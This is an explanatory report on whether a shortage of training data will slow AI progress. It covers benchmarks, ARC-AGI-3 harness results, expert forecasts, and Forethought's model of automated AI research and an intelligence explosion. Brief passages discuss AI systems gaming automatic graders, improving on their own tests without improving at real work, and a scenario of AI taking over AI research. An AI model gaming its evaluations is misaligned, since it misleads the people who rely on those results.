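Such sums buy very little text. At $150 an hour, $1 billion pays for 6.7 million hours of work. If the experts typed 40 words a minute without pausing, they would produce about 21 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4's pre-training text. So developers must be paying for quality or coverage rather than quantity. Environments are also useful because a model can attempt the same task many times.

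Forethought argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This seems plausible, though nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more text. Developers' spending on expert data is only weak evidence that the shortage slowed progress, because they would also buy such data if web text were unlimited but lacked examples of the right skills.

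### Progress on the index since 2024

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 167 in another edition of the index. Either way, the best score rose by about 24 points in the 21 months after o1, or about 14 a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to a chart by Globaia, a data-visualisation group.

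Some of the frontier's apparent rise of 7 or 8 points in two months could come from changes in how Epoch AI calculates the index. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, and the newer chart has GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126. It has also adopted a different statistical model, which Barry (2026) introduces in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a better way to estimate uncertainty.

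The index probably also overstates the gains from reinforcement learning. Benchmarks and RL environments both work best with tasks that a program can check, so developers can train most directly for the skills that are easiest to measure. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone. Office work is a harder test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard the institute sets for an employee. Progress may have been much slower on work that is hard to check.

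Still, the record since 2024 counts against the prediction that AI would stall once pre-training on web text brought smaller gains. It gives less support to the idea that methods alone can make up for missing data, because developers introduced a new training method and new training material at the same time. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train models with the old and new methods on both old and new environments, as Patel and Han did with recipes and web text for pre-training. They can't do this for the leading models, because DeepSeek published its method for R1 but not the training data, and OpenAI has published neither for o1.

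## Comparisons with human learning, and what researchers think is missing

New employees usually learn unfamiliar office work within a few months, and children learn to speak from far less language than any commercial model is trained on. Many researchers conclude that today's methods lack something important. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a person's training data, since different definitions give amounts that differ by factors of thousands.

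### How large the gap is

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. One hundred million words is about 133 million tokens, and DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, about 250,000 times as many. Warstadt and colleagues estimate the gap between children and models at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026.

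The comparison is a little unfair because the model also learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages. But even if only 1% of its text bears on anything a 13-year-old knows, the gap is still 2,500-fold. The best recipe for scarce data in the experiments of Kim and colleagues cut the data needed by a factor of about five. Closing even this smaller gap would take nearly five such savings multiplied together.

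The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much improved methods can achieve with only about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). In the first year, the best entry scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried giving their models simple text first and harder text later, as in childhood, but this mostly failed.

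The 2024 winner combined two training objectives, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. The organisers also found that scores rose with training compute, even though all entrants had the same number of words. Entrants were partly making up for scarce text by going over it many times, which no child does. In 2025 the organisers limited them to ten passes. The contest is good evidence that existing methods can learn much of English grammar from a child-sized corpus. It provides little evidence about whether such a corpus could teach a model to reason or hold a useful conversation.

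The ratio of machine to human experience is easier to analyse for driving. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, reports that its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or about 133,000 times as long.

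But Waymo drove most of those miles after its cars could already drive. It had covered about 20 million miles in early 2020, the year it opened a fully driverless service to the public. Counting only those miles lowers the ratio to 13,000. The learner also started lessons with 16 years of experience, or about 93,000 waking hours, in seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Waymo's 20 million miles took only about seven times as long to drive.

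Neither 7 nor 133,000 is right. Most of a teenager's waking hours have nothing to do with roads, and the lower figure leaves out the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation. The software and the teenager also reach different levels of skill. Waymo's own analyses show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, while newly licensed teenagers crash more than most drivers. Still, a person learns to drive in 50 hours, and it is unclear whether the 93,000 waking hours beforehand explain that or whether people have a better way of learning.

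### Four views of what is missing

Ilya Sutskever thinks the main problem is generalisation, meaning how well a learner copes with situations unlike those it practised. In a November 2025 interview, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, because developers train them so heavily on tasks like those in the benchmarks. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer). He has not said publicly what method would fix the problem.

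Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that models need to learn how the physical world works and that text is a poor source for this. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes in 16,000 waking hours. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, come to 1.3 × 10^14 bytes. By this measure, the child learns no more efficiently than the model, only from different data. But children who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason well, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes human learning efficient.

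LeCun's remedy is a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). During training, the program hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a second network predicts the summary of the hidden part. A model that predicts pixels has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move, whereas JEPA's summary can omit the leaves and still include a car in front of the tree. The encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same summary for every video, so the training program takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

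Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories. The model needed few robot recordings because it had already learned so much from video. But a million hours is about 170 years of waking life, so the result is stronger evidence for LeCun's view of what kind of data to use than for any claim that such models learn as efficiently as humans.

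In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that models trained on human data to imitate people can't go far beyond what people already know. They think agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

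A basic tool for this kind of learning is the temporal-difference method, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, partly with Andrew Barto. In a simple form, a program keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out from each situation s, and after every step it makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + a × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

where s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received on the way and a is the learning rate. Say a game-playing program gives itself a 50% chance of winning, makes a move, and now puts its chance at 70%. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%, without waiting for the game to end. Dopamine cells in animal brains appear to signal much the same difference.

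Experience can supply data on skills that nobody has written down, which improves coverage. It does much less for sample efficiency. AlphaZero, for example, needed 44 million games to master chess. Transformer describes the goal as a system that learns from experience and needs little of it, and says a good world model might help because an agent could try actions in the model before taking them. So far, this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

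Others think the most important gap is that models stop learning once developers release them. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in 2025 that employees are valuable more because they pick up context and learn from their mistakes over months than because of their raw intelligence. A language model's parameters stay fixed between training runs, so a correction made in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless someone includes it in the prompt. Developers can't simply keep training the model on every conversation, because a network that learns new material tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

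Investors have backed all four views. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. According to press reports, LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence each raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026. Adaption, a start-up that aims to build models that keep adapting while people use them, raised about $50 million. The public evidence for LeCun's and Silver's approaches still comes mostly from their work at Meta and DeepMind.

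Transformer notes that world models already generate photorealistic images and help train self-driving cars. Many of these are generative models that predict pixels, an approach LeCun advises against. Their success shows that video is useful training data, but it is little evidence for JEPA.

### Evolution, and learning inside a prompt

A common reply is that people only seem to learn efficiently because evolution did most of the training. Newborns prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth, so they don't start from nothing, but the size of the genome limits how much evolution can explain. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 2,000 times as much space.

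Evolution could have passed on a good learning rule and a few useful biases, which are methods, but it can't have passed on anything like the contents of a trained model. If evolution explains the human advantage, that advantage came from a very long search for a better method. AI researchers might find one too, or they might need a similarly large search. Sutskever adds that evolution plausibly prepared people for seeing and walking but not for programming, which they also learn from little data.

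The second reply is that the comparison uses the wrong kind of learning. A 16-year-old in a first driving lesson resembles a trained model that is given a new task in its prompt, and models can learn a good deal from a prompt. In 2024, Google put a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the prompt of Gemini 1.5. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later research found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences and very little from the grammatical explanations, so the model probably learned more narrowly than the person did.

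This reply weakens the claim that models can't learn from a few examples. It leaves the complaint that they don't learn after release mostly intact, because Gemini's knowledge of Kalamang disappears when the conversation ends. Developers can save notes and load them into later prompts. Whether this can replace months of experience on a job is mostly an empirical question, and the most informative recent evidence comes from a set of video games.

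### ARC-AGI-3

Sceptics have repeatedly proposed tests that they expected AI systems could not pass through scaling alone. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76%. People who think scaling is enough often cite this result, but o3 also used a new training method, so Chollet could fairly say that the test had required a new idea, which OpenAI had found.

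ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to testing what the sceptics say is missing. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that a model has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and plan, all without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. At launch, the foundation squared the ratio of human to model actions, so a model that took ten times as many actions as people to finish a level earned 1% for it.

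No leading model scored as high as 1% when ARC-AGI-3 was released. The next models also scored below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Less than six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that runs a model through the test and determines what it can remember between moves. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also accepts a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. These are the main results for OpenAI's models:

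| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning switched off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticises this comparison because the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported a perfect score for Astra's successor, which adds almost nothing to the 99.9% result.

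Some models' apparent inability to learn was partly a problem of memory. OpenAI announced in July that it had tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise a conversation that had grown too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one. The company gave the model no new training data for this.

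Astra also learned efficiently. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up for the purpose. These rules can reasonably be called a world model, and Astra built it after its training had ended. Unless the result has another explanation, it contradicts any claim made in March that language models could not do this.

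The reason Astra succeeded is much less clear. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, training data or training details, so outsiders can't say whether the gain came from scale, a new method or practice on thousands of similar games. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and developers can write more like them. If OpenAI trained Astra on such games, better data coverage would explain a good part of the improvement. The games used for scoring are hidden, so Astra can't simply have memorised them, but it could have been trained on games of the same general type.

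The comparison of actions also counts only what Astra did inside each game. It leaves out everything Astra learned from beforehand, just as the 50 hours leave out a learner driver's childhood, so Astra's result does not narrow the 250,000-fold gap in training text. The games are also small and played on a grid, where each action has an immediate and predictable effect. They do not test LeCun's claims about the physical world or the problem of learning a job over several months.

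### What experts think

The most quoted survey on whether scaling is enough comes from the 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 members of the research community who responded, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

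The survey's respondents chose to take part, and about two thirds worked at universities, where few people can train the largest models. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, because someone who answered before reasoning models became common may have taken it to mean only pre-training. The question was about whether current approaches are sufficient, so the answers don't directly show whether data is what limits progress now.

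*AI Goes Mainstream*, the third five-yearly report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), appeared in November 2026. The panel concluded that ever more compute and data had driven the main advances of the past five years, but that this approach was running into limits on both, according to Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The limits are a shortage of new high-quality data and the high cost of compute, according to Constantin (2026), *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel expects progress to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

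Twelve experts wrote this report under the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. It gives the view they reached after discussion, not the results of a poll, so it can't show how common that view is. One of them, Sara Hooker, co-founded Adaption, which gives her a commercial stake in alternatives to scaling. Still, the report's judgement is milder than the AAAI result. A company that turns from larger pre-training runs to longer reasoning is changing its methods, but it doesn't need the kind of missing ingredient that LeCun or Sutskever has in mind.

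In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bet that another architecture exists that would improve on Transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, treats this as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI. The words Marcus quotes, with several cuts, don't go that far. Altman predicted that a better architecture exists and recommended using AI to look for it, but he could still think that the present one would also reach AGI, but more slowly.

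### How past forecasts have fared

AI researchers have a mixed record of predicting progress in their own field. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for experienced forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. For MATH, a set of competition problems, their median forecast was 12.7%, but the best model reached 50.3%. They also guessed too low on the MMLU exam, predicting 57% when the actual score was 68%. They guessed too high on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation.

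In a larger tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, participants estimated the probability that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put it at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In both cases the forecasters committed themselves in advance, so their predictions are better evidence than famous quotations picked out afterwards.

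Forecasts of more distant events are even less reliable. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. Some of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey answered a question about when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their median estimate was 2116, although this should happen no later than machines outperforming people at every task. The change of wording moved the estimate by almost 70 years, so respondents probably have no settled view, and the AAAI question may have been just as sensitive to wording.

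Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the new report, asks why insiders underestimated how far scaling the Transformer would go. The AI100 panel now says scaling is reaching its limits, but the field it is reporting on misjudged those limits in the previous five years. The panel may be right, since the disclosed training sets have stopped growing, but its members' expertise adds little to that evidence.

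Forecasts that overestimated AI's progress have mostly concerned practical work. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, also overestimated progress, as did extrapolations of METR's task lengths. Using figures from inside OpenAI, he finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either had implied.

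Naam suspects that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with a clear right answer, and that such tasks are rare in real work. Five months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but his explanation fits the other cases. Forecasters underestimated AI on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and overestimated it in hospitals. If the pattern holds, the surprising success on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to how soon models will learn a job the way a new employee does.

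## Whether automated AI research could overcome a shortage of data

A system that learned an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee would need far less data than today's AI systems. Human researchers have not found a method for this, but AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. No one has yet seen whether they can find one before a lack of data holds them back, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and a few rough measurements. The most detailed argument that they could is in the September 2026 Forethought essay that separates data quantity, quality and coverage.

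### Three phases

Forethought expects progress to come in three phases. First, developers keep scaling up until AI systems match people at AI research, meaning that a company would get as much done with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. A "software intelligence explosion" follows, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software while the number of chips stays roughly the same. Finally, the resulting systems learn thousands of ordinary jobs from data about each one.

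A shortage of data could considerably delay the start of automated AI research. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers decide which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of AI research.

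Forethought does not expect data quantity to matter much during the explosion, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data may account for much of past software progress, so a forecast that extends the trend may assume that data will keep getting better. Forethought concedes this, and its argument therefore depends heavily on data quality.

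### From digital tasks to ordinary jobs

Today's models would need millions of examples of every job to automate the economy, but Forethought expects automated AI researchers to first find a more sample-efficient learning method and then apply it to ordinary work. A learning method transfers to new problems better than a trained network, whose parameters fit particular tasks. For example, Google researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people use learning abilities that evolved among hunters to study string theory.

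These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but Forethought's argument also requires the method to stay sample-efficient there. When Google researchers applied the Transformer to photographs in 2020, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet, and overtook them only when trained on much larger collections. In the human example, learning evolved in a messy physical world and later turned out to work on tidy abstract problems. Automated AI researchers in a data centre would have to make the opposite move, from tidy problems to the messy world.

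Forethought proposes that researchers develop a learning method on mathematics and programming, test how quickly AI can use it to learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a few real jobs, and revise the method until it transfers. It expects the remaining data to be quick to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

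Companies might refuse to share their data, though. Forethought imagines three firms in the sandwich industry that earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the firm that held out would get $4 of that because its data would be scarce. Each firm would rather hold out for $4 than take an equal $3 share of the $9, so the deal may fail even though it could make all three richer. Forethought is unsure how realistic this is, and it expects many firms to accept arrangements in which an AI system trained on their data works only for them.

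### Data that people can no longer supply

So far, developers have improved data largely by filtering out bad text and paying experts for demonstrations. Both methods draw on skill that people already have. Once AI systems surpass the best people, nobody can demonstrate anything better, and the systems will have to create better examples themselves, for instance by using a lot of compute on each problem and then training on the results. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and experts already build environments for tasks they could not solve. But Forethought expects creating such examples to be harder than collecting human work.

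It is unclear how much this would slow progress. In some fields developers have been approaching the best human level for years, and if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small. Progress could even speed up above human level. If data becomes steadily harder to improve as systems approach human level, this has already slowed past progress, and the slowdown might disappear above that level. Forethought considers a single jump in difficulty more likely than a steady increase.

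Training data would contain little about techniques that AI systems had only just invented. Today's models know the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as from the original paper. An AI system could write a paper about its new technique for the next model to read, but a model with poor sample efficiency would learn little from one paper. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on old techniques but fall behind them on techniques the systems had just invented.

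Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Companies could deal with it by generating many varied examples of the new technique, or by improving sample efficiency until a short write-up is enough for a model to learn it. After that, the problem would no longer slow progress.

### Slower steps that still get shorter

Forethought thinks data problems would slow the intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, AI systems would need four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data made both steps take 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

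This works because the delay is proportional. The table adds a third step, again a quarter as long as the one before, and compares other kinds of delay:

| Effect of the data problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months |
| Every step takes three months longer | 7 months | 4 months | 3.25 months |
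| The steps take 1.5, 6 and 24 times as long | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

With a fixed delay, such as a wait for real-world results, progress accelerates at first, but no step can take less than three months. If the delay factor quadruples at every step, progress does not accelerate at all. Forethought expects a proportional delay because no step above human level can draw on a stock of human data, so the shortage affects them all equally. This is plausible for the loss of expert demonstrations, but less certain for new techniques, because each one could take AI systems further from anything people have written about.

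### Practice that a data centre cannot supply

Sceptics expect something more like the fixed delay. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported in July 2026 that synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard the wrong answers. Messier work has no such check, and a model that doesn't understand a job well enough to do it probably can't simulate it well either.

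The article's example is self-driving cars, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have studied. The cars have improved through a cycle of practice similar to AlphaZero's, but this has taken decades instead of hours because safety and practical concerns limit how fast developers can repeat the cycle on real roads.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most jobs the necessary data does not exist, so even a huge gain in sample efficiency would not help. Programming is unusual because the web contains the finished work, which is code. For most other jobs, the web has only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. Some information, such as which product customers will prefer, does not exist until somebody offers them the choice. An isolated AI system might therefore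 keep improving on its own tests without improving at the work. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

The lack of data is a weaker objection to Forethought than it seems. New employees also start without data about their particular job and gather it as they work, which is what Forethought wants AI systems to do. Reed argues more convincingly that AI researchers could not tell which learning method does this best without trying the methods on real problems. Forethought allows for some real tests, but if a method is supposed to learn over six months on a job, each test takes six months, however fast the researchers think. They could run many tests at once, but they couldn't use the results to design the next method until the tests finished.

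Sceptics also doubt that AI research is tidy enough to automate quickly. Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that the research includes running huge computing clusters and producing chips, and that much of the knowledge it requires is in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, he would expect the recording to take months and the first attempt to learn from it to fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments for AI developers, said a shortage of experts limits this work: "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." He has a commercial interest in expertise being scarce, but he also knows the work first-hand.

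Both sides agree that AI needs new methods and that some experiments, such as testing whether a medicine slows ageing, will take many years. They disagree about whether success on digital tasks shows that a method will work elsewhere, and about how much real experience the method would need there. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 does not settle this, since those games are also digital tasks. Depending on the answers, AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, or only after 20 years or more.

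### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Forethought's example also assumes that, without data problems, each step would be shorter than the last. This comes from an earlier model, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where the contribution of better AI to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to check whether this is happening yet. Progress would keep accelerating without more staff or training compute if

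(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

One estimate puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled every year. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

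The best available estimate of the actual effect comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

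Other reasonable inputs change the answer. The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. But Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other inputs unchanged, that would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% effect would exceed. However, Ho's figure includes gains from better data. If companies have to keep buying more of that data from experts, those gains depend on an outside input, and the feedback does not sustain itself.

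A shortage of data could also make the acceleration narrow, with AI systems improving quickly at optimising software, where a program can check results, and much more slowly at other work. Even the improvement in software could run out if AI helps with only part of the process. Suppose two stages of training use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute falls by only about half.

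Fast progress alone would not show that self-sustaining feedback had begun. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without such feedback, and the feedback can begin before progress visibly accelerates.

### Whether new ideas are becoming scarcer

AI researchers would also need promising ideas to work on. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that each breakthrough draws so much attention that it uses up the variety from which the next one could come. They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract from 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers spread their attention over these words. The coefficient is 0 when all words are equally common and approaches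 1 when a few dominate. It was flat until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%, which could explain much of the concentration. The concentration therefore doesn't show that AI researchers are trying fewer methods. Lu and colleagues also found that 54% of 918,862 moves between AI, systems and theory ended in AI. The shift toward AI is smaller than this figure may suggest, because anyone who switches back and forth between AI and another field makes half of their moves into AI.

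The study counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and then rarer. The number of nouns in use later fell below the fitted growth curve, with a slight drop following AlexNet and a steep one following the Transformer.

But new nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that researchers can describe new methods in familiar words, and that the data leaves out much unpublished work at companies. Computer scientists used both "attention" and "transformer" long before 2017, so the count probably missed the most important new method of the period. The count also needs the following year's papers to confirm a noun, and the data ends in December 2025, so missing papers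 may explain some of the latest decline. Lu and colleagues themselves say that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a firm conclusion about language models.

AI systems kept improving quickly while researchers concentrated on fewer approaches, so if this concentration does harm, it is more likely to delay a successor to the Transformer than to slow progress with the Transformer itself. Automated research could help, because a company could assign thousands of automated researchers to unpopular approaches. But it might also make the narrowing worse. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that AI tools have narrowed the range of science so far, and models trained on published research may well be biased toward the approaches that dominate it.

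## How coal and oil are used as comparisons for training data

Nobody has seen how a long shortage of training data ends, so people often use the history of fuel to predict it. The British entrepreneur Clive Humby coined the slogan "data is the new oil" in 2006, but it means little more than that data is valuable. Later writers drew opposite lessons about limits from coal and oil.

### Newcomen's engine and the tin mines

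Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, compared training data to coal in *Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt* (2016), a blog post published days before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had already played more games than any person could in a lifetime. Lawrence thought this was typical, since programs that recognised speech or objects also needed far more examples than people do. In *The Data Delusion*, a talk that year, he said that data and computing power had changed greatly over 20 years but the underlying technology had changed little.

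Lawrence compared machine learning to the steam engine Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. The engine cooled its steam by spraying water into the cylinder, so every stroke wasted heat on warming the metal again. It burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coalfields, and the tin mines of Newcomen's own south-west England gained little from it. Lawrence compared the big internet companies to the coalfields and medicine to the tin mines, because a rare disease will never have enough patients for a wasteful learning method. He argued that machine learning needed an equivalent of James Watt's later invention, the separate condenser, a second vessel for cooling the steam that kept the cylinder hot and roughly doubled the engine's efficiency. The Guardian took up the comparison that September, by which time Lawrence was at Amazon, and Slashdot covered it in *Why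 Data Is the New Coal*.

Lawrence also suggested an equivalent of the condenser. Ordinary training finds one good setting of a network's parameters. He wanted to average over many settings that fit the data, which should help most when data is scarce and make no difference when it is plentiful. He was not a neutral judge, because he was well known for his work on Gaussian processes, the mathematical tool he recommended. Developers of language models mostly found more data instead, although the ensembles of Kim and colleagues are a crude version of his idea.

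Those ensembles cut the data needed about fivefold, a larger gain than the doubling of coal efficiency that Lawrence credits to Watt's condenser. By that standard, an improvement comparable to Watt's already exists, at least for small models. But the ensembles also took far more compute than ordinary training, while Watt's customers saved coal without a comparable increase in their use of anything else.

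The history of steam fits the comparison less neatly than Lawrence suggests. Cornish mines installed dozens of Newcomen engines after Parliament relieved them of the duty on coal in 1741, so cheaper fuel partly substituted for a better engine. In the early 1770s, the engineer John Smeaton raised the efficiency of Newcomen's design by well over half through careful measurement and adjustment, without any new principle. Early locomotives had no condenser, although Lawrence says the condenser made steam practical for railways. They relied on high-pressure steam, a different invention, which Watt distrusted. If learning methods improve in the same way, their progress may not depend on a single breakthrough.

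Physicists have calculated the maximum work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent limit for how much a model can learn from a token, so nobody knows how much improvement is still possible.

### Oil as a warning and as a reassurance

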